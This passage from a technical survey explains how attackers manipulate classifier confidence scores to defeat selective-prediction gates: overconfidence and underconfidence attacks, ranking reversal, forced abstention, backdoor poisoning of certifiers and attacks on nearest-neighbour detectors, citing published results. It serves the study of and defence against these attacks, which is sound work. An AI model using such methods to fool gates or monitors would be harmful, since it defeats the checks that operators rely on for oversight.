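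They also propose testing whether the ranking can improve by training a second model to predict, for each input, whether the first model's answer is correct. If the second model does this better than the first model's confidence score, the input contains information that the score doesn't use. If no second model can beat the score, its ranking is already close to the best available. This test goes further than a calibration check, which a useless score can pass, as the first section explained.

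The analysis treats all errors as equally costly, and most of the experiments use images. It has no separate term for an attacker. The closest is the shift term, which Rabanser and Papernot bound by a measure of distance between the training and test distributions. An attacker who sends enough queries can make that distance large. In the example with 200 repeated errors, the attacker supplies a sixth of all queries. The model is right on 900 of the 1,200 inputs, so an ideal gate releasing 1,000 answers would be 90% accurate, but the real one is 78.4% accurate. The gap has grown from 2 points to 11.6, although the score still ranks the original 1,000 inputs the same way.

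## How an attacker changes confidence without changing the answer

Scaling up the logits raises the confidence score without changing the answer. In a classifier with two labels, logits of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.731, logits of 4 and 2 give 0.881, and logits of 6 and 3 give 0.953. A gate with the 0.95 threshold from the first section would release the answer only in the last case.

With two labels, the score is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the gap between the logits, so a threshold of 0.95 requires a gap of about 2.94. An attacker who sends images can't set the logits directly, but can move the gap by making many small changes whose effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which usually run from 0 to 1. Suppose that changing one value by a full unit would move the gap by 0.01 on average. If the attacker changes every value by only 0.002, each in the direction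 that helps, the gap moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.002, or about 3. A gap of 1 becomes 4, and the score rises from 0.73 to 0.98. Real networks aren't linear, but a linear approximation is often good for changes this small.

### The attacker's objective

Let $U(x)$ be a measure of uncertainty, such as 1 minus the top softmax value, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the model's answer. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

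$$\min_{\delta}\ \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ \hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x).$$

This is an overconfidence attack when $\gamma = 1$ and an underconfidence attack when $\gamma = -1$. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) omits the last condition because its attacker doesn't care whether the answer is correct. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) requires the answer to stay the same.

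Keeping the answer fixed hides the attack from an operator who monitors accuracy. It also makes an overconfidence attack easier. To change an answer, an attacker has to push the input past the point where two labels tie. Uncertainty rises up to that point and falls after it, as Ledda and colleagues observed in their experiments. An attacker who only wants higher confidence can move the input away from the tie from the start.

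Ledda and colleagues class overconfidence attacks as integrity violations because people then trust answers they should have doubted. They class underconfidence attacks as availability violations because people disregard answers they could have used. An attacker can also combine the two so that wrong answers receive higher confidence than correct ones. The first section's example, with 900 correct answers out of 1,000, an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, shows the loss each attack could cause if it succeeded on every query.

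| Attack | Answers released | Wrong answers among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 16 | 2,600 |
| Lower every score | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Raise every score | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Raise the scores of wrong answers, lower those of correct ones | 100 | 100 | 14,500 |

The model's accuracy is 90% in every row. In the last row, the operator would do better without a gate, since releasing everything costs only 10,000. But the attack in that row requires access to other people's queries, for example through a compromised camera or the software that passes images to the model. An attacker who controls only their own queries can get the model's wrong answers to those queries released or fill the review queue.

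### Reversing the ranking

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack of the kind in the last row. For each image, the attack finds the direction of change that raises the score of the model's current answer. It takes one step in that direction if the answer is wrong and one step in the opposite direction if the answer is right. If the step changes the answer, the attack tries a smaller one, and if no step works, it leaves the image unchanged.

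They tested five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The white-box attacker had full access to the network, while the black-box attacker could query it only for labels and computed the attack steps on ten separately trained ResNet50 networks. The table gives the selective risk, averaged over all release rates, for ResNet50 and the smaller EfficientNetB0, two of the five networks tested. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

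| Budget | EfficientNetB0, white-box | EfficientNetB0, black-box | ResNet50, white-box | ResNet50, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.9% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.00005 | 8.1% | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% | 7.9% | 26.9% | 14.2% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 43.7% |
| 0.05 | not tested | 30.1% | not tested | 45.7% |

EfficientNetB0 is wrong on 22.3% of the images with or without the attack, so a gate that released answers at random would have an average selective risk of 22.3%. The worst possible ranking puts every error first, which gives a selective risk of 100% up to a release rate of 22.3% and an average of 55.8%. The white-box attack reached an average of 55.3%, nearly the maximum for any attack on the ranking. An operator who released only the most confident 20% of answers would have released almost entirely wrong ones.

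The smallest budgets matter only if the attacker can supply unrounded numbers to the network. An ordinary image file stores each value in 256 steps, so rounding would erase a change of 0.0005, which is about an eighth of one step. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, so a file can hold it, and a person would probably not see it.

Galil and El-Yaniv then attacked more elaborate confidence scores, including those from ensembles of ResNet50 networks. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, the average selective risk was 26.9% for a single network, 15.5% for an ensemble of five and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. At a budget of 0.005, the ensembles lost almost all of this advantage, with risks of 52.3% for five networks and 51.0% for ten. The black-box attack on the ensemble was stronger when the attacker's own networks had the same architecture as the ensemble (27.9% at a budget of 0.005)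 than when they had other architectures (18.2%).

Monte Carlo dropout, which uses many randomized runs, did no better. The attacker could target either the dropout score or the plain softmax value. At the larger white-box budget, attacking softmax usually did more harm. For MobileNetV2, another of the five networks, average selective risk rose from about 9% to 62% when the attack targeted softmax and to 59% when it targeted the dropout score. Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that attacking softmax affects the distance to a tie more directly. Keeping the choice of score secret therefore offers the operator little protection.

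SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide which answers to release at a chosen release rate. On CIFAR-10, a version that released 64.8% of its answers had a selective risk of 0.12%. An attack with a budget of 0.005 raised this to 7.96% at the same release rate. The network was wrong on 5.17% of all images. If it had released all of those errors, its selective risk would have been 5.17/64.8, or 7.98%, so under attack it released nearly all of them. Here, too, attacking the softmax value did slightly more harm than attacking the output that decides what to release.

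They also attacked a version of EfficientNetB0 given adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, and concluded that this gave no significant protection. Their figures do show some protection at a white-box budget of 0.0005, where the average selective risk was 14.5% instead of 29.2%. At 0.005 it was 57.0%, slightly worse than without the training. They suggest that standard adversarial training prepares a network for larger changes that cross the boundary between labels, and that training on confidence attacks might work better.

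### What later attacks added

An attack that takes a single step can overshoot if the step is long. For three of the five networks, at release rates around 60%, the black-box attack did more harm with a budget of 0.005 than with one of 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv proposed taking many small steps instead, and later attacks do so.

Before these attacks, researchers had mostly studied uncertainty as a way to detect inputs that cause wrong answers. Ledda and colleagues describe a 2017 detector that used disagreement between dropout runs to catch 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner evaded it 98% of the time that same year, though with much larger changes to the images. Their attack had to both cause a wrong answer and lower the uncertainty.

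Ledda and colleagues drop the first requirement. Their most effective attack removes disagreement by pushing every dropout run, or every network in an ensemble, towards the label that they already favour on average. They tested only overconfidence attacks, on CIFAR-10, with budgets of up to 8/255 (about 0.031). At the largest budget, the variance fell to about $10^{-6}$ between the networks of an ensemble, but only to about $10^{-4}$ between runs of a network trained with dropout. They concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv had found them more robust than a single network.

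The two findings are compatible because Galil and El-Yaniv measured the ranking, which can stay the same even when variance falls on every input. Ledda and colleagues also made a different comparison, between ensembles and dropout. Their result may be partly due to the ensemble using the same five networks every time, which lets the attacker optimize against exactly the networks that will produce the score, while dropout uses new random parts of the network on each run. The attacks in both studies still broke every method they were tried on.

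Ledda and colleagues also tested unfamiliar inputs by giving networks trained on CIFAR-10 a mix of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Without an attack, a gate based on uncertainty rejected mostly CIFAR-100 images first. As they altered the CIFAR-100 images more, the gate began to reject CIFAR-10 images first instead. A score based on the distance to the nearest class centre performed worse even under small changes, because the attacker only has to move the input towards a centre, not make several predictions agree.

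Obadinma and colleagues studied calibration and extended the attacks to vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same architecture as large language models. They used CIFAR-100, the Caltech-101 object photographs, and German traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, a black-box underconfidence attack left a ResNet-50's accuracy at 88% but lowered its average confidence from 0.92 to 0.47 and raised its expected calibration error from 0.05 to 0.54. The median attack took 43 queries.

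The overconfidence attack raised average confidence on the same images to 0.996, but the calibration error rose only to 0.12. This attack is more dangerous for the gate. With an average that high, at most 8% of the scores can lie below 0.95, so a gate with that threshold would release at least 92% of the answers. On Caltech-101, the attack even reduced the calibration error, from 0.035 to 0.028, because the network had been underconfident before. An operator who monitored only accuracy and calibration error there would not have noticed the attack.

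Small decreases in confidence generally took fewer queries than small increases. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet-50 was about 90% confident and tried to change that confidence by 10 percentage points. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For the vision transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. The shape of the softmax function explains part of this difference. With two labels, going from 0.90 to 0.80 requires shrinking the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 requires widening it by 2.4.

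Detectors built for ordinary adversarial images had trouble with these attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated ordinary black-box attacks from clean images with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance, for overconfidence attacks and about 0.7 for underconfidence attacks. White-box overconfidence attacks were easier to find, with an AUROC of 0.94, so some of these attacks can be detected.

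Researchers have since applied the idea to generated answers, in a 2026 attack on vision-language models and a backdoor that manipulates language models' confidence.

### What the attacker has to know

To reverse the ranking, an attacker has to know which of the model's answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this practical weakness, since someone who knew that for every input would have little need for the model. They suggest that the attacker could get the missing labels from another accurate model.

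Suppose the attacker in the 1,000-query example guesses whether an answer is correct with 90% accuracy, for correct and wrong answers alike. The attacker raises the scores of the answers it guesses are wrong, which include 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones, and lowers the rest. If every attempt succeeds, half of the 180 released answers are wrong. That error rate is much lower than the 100% in the earlier table but still five times the model's own.

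Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks don't need the true label, because they only raise or lower confidence in the answer the model already gives. Obadinma and colleagues compared attacks that use true labels with attacks that don't. Their strongest attack needs true labels because it raises the confidence of wrong answers to 100% and lowers that of correct ones as far as possible. With $K$ labels and accuracy $q$, it could in theory raise the calibration error to $1 - q/K$, or 0.99 for the CIFAR-100 network. It reached 0.61 in the steps they allowed. An attack that set each score to a random target, without using true labels, reached 0.56. Knowing the right answers therefore adds little to an attacker's ability to damage calibration. It matters more for ranking wrong answers above correct ones, because the attacker has to know which scores to raise.

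Some attackers want a particular outcome, whether or not it is correct. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a saboteur who tries to bankrupt a lender by raising the model's confidence whenever its answer is "approve" and lowering it whenever its answer is "reject". A dishonest applicant has a simpler task, because if the model's answer is already "approve" but its confidence is slightly too low for the answer to be released, the applicant only has to raise that one score.

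Attacks also differ in which model outputs they need. The black-box attack by Obadinma and colleagues needs the confidence score after each query, so an operator can hamper it by withholding scores. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack needs only labels, because the attacker computes the input changes on substitute networks. How well such changes transfer between networks varies. When Obadinma and colleagues took images altered to lower a vision transformer's confidence and gave them to a ResNet-50, the ResNet-50's average confidence fell from 0.92 to between 0.73 and 0.78.

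They also averaged the outputs of the two networks. The white-box attack on the transformer alone lowered the pair's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.64, and the pair's calibration error under this attack was only 0.048. Calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen below 69%. An attack meant to leave a system's answers unchanged may change them if the attacker hasn't modelled the system exactly, which makes the attack easier to notice.

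### Forced abstention

An underconfidence attack succeeds when the gate works as designed and abstains on a suspicious input. The better a gate is at abstaining on such inputs, the easier it may be for an attacker to make it abstain.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this on an industrial maintenance system. A neural network uses sensor data to predict how many more cycles an engine can run, and a language model decides what maintenance to order. Before the language model acts, a gate compares the prediction with the engine's recent history. Remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the gate sends the case to a human planner if the prediction falls too far outside these limits.

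On simulated turbofan engines, the gate sent 2.7% of normal cases to a planner. Arunkumar and colleagues then fitted a small disturbance of the sensor data to trigger the gate, and it abstained on 96.1% of queries. With a history of 5 earlier predictions instead of 30, it abstained on 98.8%. The disturbance does change the model's answer, the predicted number, but the gate stops the altered prediction from leading to a wrong order. The harm is the extra work for planners. At an assumed $45 per case for a planner's time, the attack costs $43 per decision, compared with $6.90 for normal operation including the cost of unnecessary maintenance.

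The gate was guaranteed to send, on average, at most 5% of an undisturbed engine's cases to a planner. Like the bounds in the previous section, this guarantee doesn't cover attacks.

Arunkumar and colleagues don't claim to defend against forced abstention, but they argue that it is at least "loud", because an operator whose gate suddenly abstains on nearly everything learns that something is wrong, whereas a successful overconfidence attack misleads the operator. This is true of an attack on the whole fleet, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. Even without an attack, a tenth of the engines had more than about 7.6% of their cases sent to a planner, so an engine whose rate an attacker raised from 2% to 7% would not stand out. In a lending system, an attacker who wants a particular applicant turned away needs only one abstention.

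A visible attack can also do lasting damage. Arunkumar and colleagues note that operators switch such monitors off because of frequent false alarms, and an attacker might force abstentions for that purpose. The researchers suggest testing for unusual abstention rates and limiting how many cases each machine can send to a planner, but they evaluated neither. A limit would protect the planners' time, but the system would still have to handle the cases over the limit. If it released those answers unchecked, an attack on availability would become an attack on integrity.

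### Poisoning aimed at the fallback

An attacker can also set up abstentions in advance by corrupting the training data. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrates this attack on systems that use a certifier to decide whether to release an answer. The certifier tries to prove that no change to the input within a perturbation budget could alter the model's answer. If it finds no proof, the system abstains and turns to a fallback.

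Their formulas show what this costs. If the system abstains on a share $a$ of its inputs, its average utility and its average cost per input are

$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and a simple fallback 80%. If an attack raises $a$, the share of answers withheld, from 5% to 90%, the system's accuracy falls from 97.1% to 81.8%. These accuracy figures are simplified, because a gate that withholds hard cases leaves the model with easier ones. If the fallback is instead a reviewer who costs 5 per case, the review cost per query rises from 0.25 to 4.50. Reviewers also have limited time, so a team that can handle 100 cases a day but receives 900 falls behind by 800 every day.

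To make a certifier fail, Lorenz and colleagues added images with a small visible mark and random labels, amounting to 1% of the training set. The network can't learn a stable answer for marked images, so its logits for them stay too close together for the certifier to succeed. On handwritten digits, with ordinary training and a certification budget of 0.02, poisoning reduced the share of clean test images certified only from 87.5% to 86.6%, so an operator testing the model on clean images before deployment would have seen almost no difference. The share of marked images certified fell from 88.3% to 15.6%. The largest drop across all their experiments was 95 percentage points.

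The attack didn't always force abstention. When the network had been trained to make certification easier, the certifier still succeeded on 93.6% of marked images at a budget of 0.05. But accuracy on marked images averaged only 8.8% across the five budgets tested, so many of the certified answers must have been wrong. A certificate proves that an answer is stable under small changes, and a wrong answer can be stable too. Here, poisoning meant to overload the fallback would instead have led the system to release errors.

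A supplier who trains the model can build in the weakness directly, without relying on poisoned data. With full control of training, Lorenz and colleagues brought the certified share of marked images down to 20.5% at the same budget of 0.05, while the share for clean images stayed at 94.4%. (In the Mirage attack from *Confidential Guardian*, the party that trains the model to abstain is the operator itself.)

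Two thought experiments show how the trigger for such a backdoor can reach inputs sent by people who know nothing about it. In one, a sticker on a traffic sign makes every passing car with the compromised model hand control back to its driver. In the other, an attacker plants the trigger in a software library that many apps use, so an app store's malware scanner sends all those apps to manual review, which delays their release.

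Poisoning the training data can also make a model highly confident around a chosen unfamiliar input, as in 2023 work by Zeng and others that Obadinma and colleagues cite. In both cases the attacker changes the model before the query arrives, so the perturbation budget that researchers set for test-time attacks doesn't constrain the attacker. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing backdoor defences to their attack and found that the defences had little or no effect.

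## Judging an answer by its support in the training data

A softmax value only measures how a class scores relative to the other known classes, so it can be high even when the training data have no bearing on the input. Papernot attributes this weakness to the usual training objective, which treats every example as unambiguous and pushes the network towards 100% confidence in that example's label.

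The alternative is to check whether training examples similar to the input have the label the model chose. A score based on this check can be low for every label at once, unlike softmax values.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $k$ training examples closest to an input and takes a vote among their labels. It tends to do poorly when it compares raw images pixel by pixel. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, measure closeness inside a neural network instead. Each layer of the network turns the output of the layer before it into a new list of numbers, called a representation of the input. They reason that when a network gets an input wrong, some layer must have moved it away from its own class and towards another, so the labels of its neighbours should change along the way. Their method looks for this disagreement:

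1. Train the network as usual and store every layer's output for every training example.
2. For a new input, find the $k$ training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer, and collect their labels.
3. For each candidate label, count how many of the collected labels differ from it. This count is the nonconformity score.
4. Compute the same count for the true labels of held-out calibration examples, as in split conformal prediction.
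5. For each candidate label, find the share of calibration counts that are at least as high as its own.
6. Answer with the label that has the highest share.

If $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$ and $A$ is the collection of calibration counts, the nonconformity score and the share for label $j$ are

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\ne j\}\big|, \qquad p_j(x)=\frac{|\{a\in A : a\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

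The highest share is the answer's credibility. One minus the second-highest share is what Papernot and McDaniel call its confidence.

Suppose a network has 3 layers and 5 neighbours at each, which makes 15 votes. If 13 neighbours have label A and 2 have label B, the nonconformity score, which is the number of neighbours with a different label, is 2 for A and 13 for B. If 40 of 100 calibration scores are at least 2 and 1 is at least 13, the shares are 0.40 for A and 0.01 for B. The answer is A, with credibility 0.40 and confidence 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

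Confidence in this narrow sense would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release an answer. Suppose the 15 votes split evenly among three labels, so that each has a nonconformity score of 10. If 3 of the 100 calibration counts are at least that high, each label's share is 0.03. Confidence is then 0.97, even though the three labels are tied. Credibility is 0.03, which correctly indicates that the training data don't support the answer. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on most inputs and relied mainly on credibility.

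Credibility also isn't the probability that the answer is correct. Even if the model never made a mistake, less typical inputs would still have low credibility. The 0.95 threshold from Chow's rule therefore doesn't apply, and the operator has to choose a threshold some other way. The calibration counts do limit how many ordinary answers a given threshold withholds. If ordinary queries are exchangeable with the calibration examples, the true label's share is below 0.1 for at most about 10% of them. Credibility is never lower than the true label's share, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 withholds at most about 10% of ordinary answers.

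The method also makes the gate much bigger, because the gate has to store the model's outputs for the whole training set, with tens of thousands of numbers per example in the early layers, and run an approximate search to find neighbours quickly. Papernot suggests elsewhere that a system might give up access to its training data after training, but a system with this gate can't do that.

### The original experiments

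Papernot and McDaniel tested the method, using 75 neighbours per layer, on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers and traffic signs. Replacing the network's answer with the neighbours' answer hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on digits, 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and 93.4% to 93.6% on signs.

Images of letters, which were unfamiliar to the digit model, received an average credibility of 6% and an average top softmax value of 33%. For CIFAR-10 photographs given to the house-number model, the averages were 15% and 52%. The two scores use different scales. With ten labels, the top softmax value can't fall below 10%, while credibility can fall to zero. A gate needs a score that separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, and comparing these averages can't show whether credibility does that better.

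The neighbours can also help the person who reviews a withheld answer. One well-known network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The nearest training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players on grass. A reviewer could infer that the ball had probably influenced the original label.

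For the first security tests, they attacked the network alone and then gave the altered images to Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy of the network alone | Accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Many small steps, budget 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Digits | Smallest change that alters the answer | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | Many small steps, budget 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
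| House numbers | Smallest change that alters the answer | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Many small steps, budget 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Smallest change that alters the answer | 3.0% | 74.5% |

An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image just past the boundary, where many of its neighbours still have the right label. The other attack moves the image further, and the neighbours' vote is then usually wrong too. But most of the wrong answers had low credibility, so a gate could have withheld them.

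None of these attacks took the neighbours into account. Papernot and McDaniel also built an attack that did, by changing an image until its first-layer output resembled that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of digits with a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house numbers with a budget of 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, so the attack had partly changed what the images showed. The case for the defence on house numbers depends heavily on that argument, because the attack usually worked there.

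### How an attacker moves the neighbours

The stored representations of the training examples are fixed, but the network computes the input's representation from its pixels. An attacker can therefore move that representation in the same way as the logits, by making many small pixel changes whose effects add up. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, with training examples labelled A near 0 and those labelled B near 10. An input at 4 has only A neighbours. If small changes to its pixels shift the output to 6, all its neighbours have label B.

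A vote count is awkward to attack because it changes in jumps, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on it and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i\sum_\lambda w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

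Here $f_\lambda$ is the output of layer $\lambda$, the $x_i$ are selected training examples, and $\eta_\lambda$ is the typical distance to the $k$-th neighbour. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input's distance from a training example increases past $\eta_\lambda$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for examples with the label the attacker wants and −1 for examples with the original label, so minimizing the sum moves the input toward the first group and away from the second.

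They rebuilt Deep k-Nearest Neighbors for handwritten digits and assumed a white-box attacker who also had the training and calibration data. The table compares their attack with Papernot and McDaniel's. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and total change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Attack | Change allowed | Accuracy | Average credibility of successful attacks |
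|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.8% | 0.66 (ordinary images) |
| Papernot and McDaniel | 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| Papernot and McDaniel | about 3.4 in total | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | about 3.4 in total | 0.6% | 0.38 |

When allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. The older attack had tried to copy one image's first-layer output, which is more than an attacker needs. Sitawarin and Wagner's model had four layers with 75 neighbours each, or 300 votes, so an attacker could lose all 75 votes in the first layer and still win with the other 225. In the example they display, most first-layer neighbours kept the right label, while nearly all the last-layer neighbours had the wrong one.

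Such a win leaves 75 disagreeing neighbours. Few ordinary images have so many, so credibility helps to detect the attack. A gate with a credibility threshold of 0.1 would have stopped most of the attacks, but 28% of the altered images would have got through at a budget of 0.2 per pixel and 43% at 0.3, where every answer was wrong. The threshold also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, counting withheld answers as errors. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't design the attack to raise credibility, so an attacker who did might get more images through.

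Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved their earlier attack by updating the selected training examples as the input moved and by starting from several points. The new attack succeeded on all 100 digits tested against each model. It needed an average total change of 1.40 to fool an ordinary network and 1.75 to fool Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. A network with adversarial training and no neighbour search was harder to fool than either, requiring 2.83. The attack also broke their own defence from *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which searches for neighbours in a single layer. Fooling that defence took an average change of 1.52, down from 2.10 with the earlier attack.

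High credibility was harder to fake. The attack needed an average change of 3.39 to reach a credibility of at least 0.275 and 4.03 to reach 1.0, compared with 1.75 to change the answer alone. Changes of this size were clearly visible and made the digit resemble the target class. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter for attacks on these digits, but warned that a better attack could prove them wrong. This is the best evidence for Papernot's expectation that a gate would make attackers work harder, but it comes from small images of digits and one small network.

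*AdvKnn* (2019) attacks the same models by training a differentiable substitute for the neighbour search. Wang, Chen and Hero (*Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, 2021) found that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness gets much worse in deeper layers. Their method searches for neighbours in an adversarially trained network, among both ordinary and attacked training images, and they report improvements on digits and CIFAR-10.

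### Ten broken detectors

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors came after many detectors meant to flag adversarial images so that the system could abstain. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and evaded them all. Against an attacker who knew everything about the defence, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

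One of the ten detectors also measured support in the training data. It calculated how close the output of the network's last hidden layer was to the outputs for training examples with the predicted label. Carlini and Wagner describe it as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier. It helped on digits, where evading it increased the average change to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases the adversarial image appeared better supported than the original, so a threshold would have withheld answers for the wrong images. This is a good reason not to generalize from the credibility results on digits.

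Keeping the training data secret didn't protect this detector on digits. The attack used only 100 random training examples, and it worked equally well when the attacker had only examples the defender had not used.

Some of the detectors had learned a quirk of the data or of a particular attack. One relied on statistical differences between ordinary and adversarial digits. These differences came from the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the original images and slightly above zero in the altered ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector, which examined the network's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. An attack designed to fool both the network and the detector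 evaded it completely.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing a manipulated image is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems.

Call a gated model robust on an ordinary input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it releases the correct answer for $x$ itself and, for every altered input within $\varepsilon$, either releases the correct answer or abstains. Tramèr uses this model to build a classifier that never abstains:

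1. Run the gated model on the input $\hat x$. If it releases an answer, return that answer.
2. If it abstains, search every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one on which it would release an answer, and return that answer.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If the gated model releases an answer for $\hat x$, the answer is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it abstains, the search is sure to find something, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the model releases an answer for $x$. The search may find a different input $x'$, but then

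$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so the answer released for $x'$ is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at half the distance. Error-correcting codes have a similar property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a gated model that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The gated model releases the classifier's answer only if the classifier gives the same answer for every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of the one received, so it may abstain on some ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right. The certifiers in the previous section approximate this rule.

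The search in step 2 is far too slow for practical use with a deep network. Tramèr argues that this shouldn't make the result much less surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data, and current evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If a detector implies a slow classifier much more robust than any known one, either someone has made a breakthrough without realizing it or the detector's evaluation is wrong.

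Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for total changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one had 30%. Another was said to handle changes to digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

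Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is not among the 14, but the reverse construction gives a standard to compare it against. Tramèr measured 94% robust accuracy for a digit classifier at a budget of 0.25 per pixel, which implies that a slow gated model can reach about 94% at a budget of 0.5. At the smaller budget of 0.3, the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors gate with a credibility threshold of 0.1 released wrong answers for 43% of images, so its robust accuracy was at most 57%.

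The theorem does not rule out useful gates. Doubling the distance is a real gain, and certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, come close to achieving it. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 per pixel, and an efficient certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. For some problems, a detector may also be easy to compute when a robust classifier is not. The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the inequality above, so it does not apply when adversarial patches are measured in the usual way, by the number of adjacent pixels changed.

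The definition of robustness behind Tramèr's result leaves out two kinds of attack that matter for a release decision. It treats abstaining on an altered input as a success, so forcing a gate to abstain doesn't count as an attack. It also counts an unaltered input as a failure whenever the model's answer is wrong, even if the gate withholds that answer, so an overconfidence attack that gets the answer released doesn't change the measure. The result limits how well gates can stop attacks that turn right answers into wrong ones, but the other two kinds of attack need separate tests.

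### Retrieval for captions and other open answers

Counting neighbours' labels works only with a fixed list of labels, and a model that writes image captions may never produce the same sentence twice. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to such models by retrieving similar examples from a separate collection of images and captions.

The starting point is a second model, such as CLIP, that converts images and texts into vectors and is trained to give matching pairs similar ones. A simple gate releases a caption if its vector is close enough to the image's vector. Sarkar and colleagues found this score unreliable, because it varied widely among correct image-label pairs and varied more for some classes than for others. Their main method makes two changes:

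- It retrieves the images most similar to the query and takes a weighted average of their captions' vectors. The gate compares the proposed caption with this average instead of with the image itself.
- It adjusts the resulting similarity for the scores of plausible but wrong captions. A similarity of 0.30 is convincing if the alternatives score 0.15, but not if they score 0.29.

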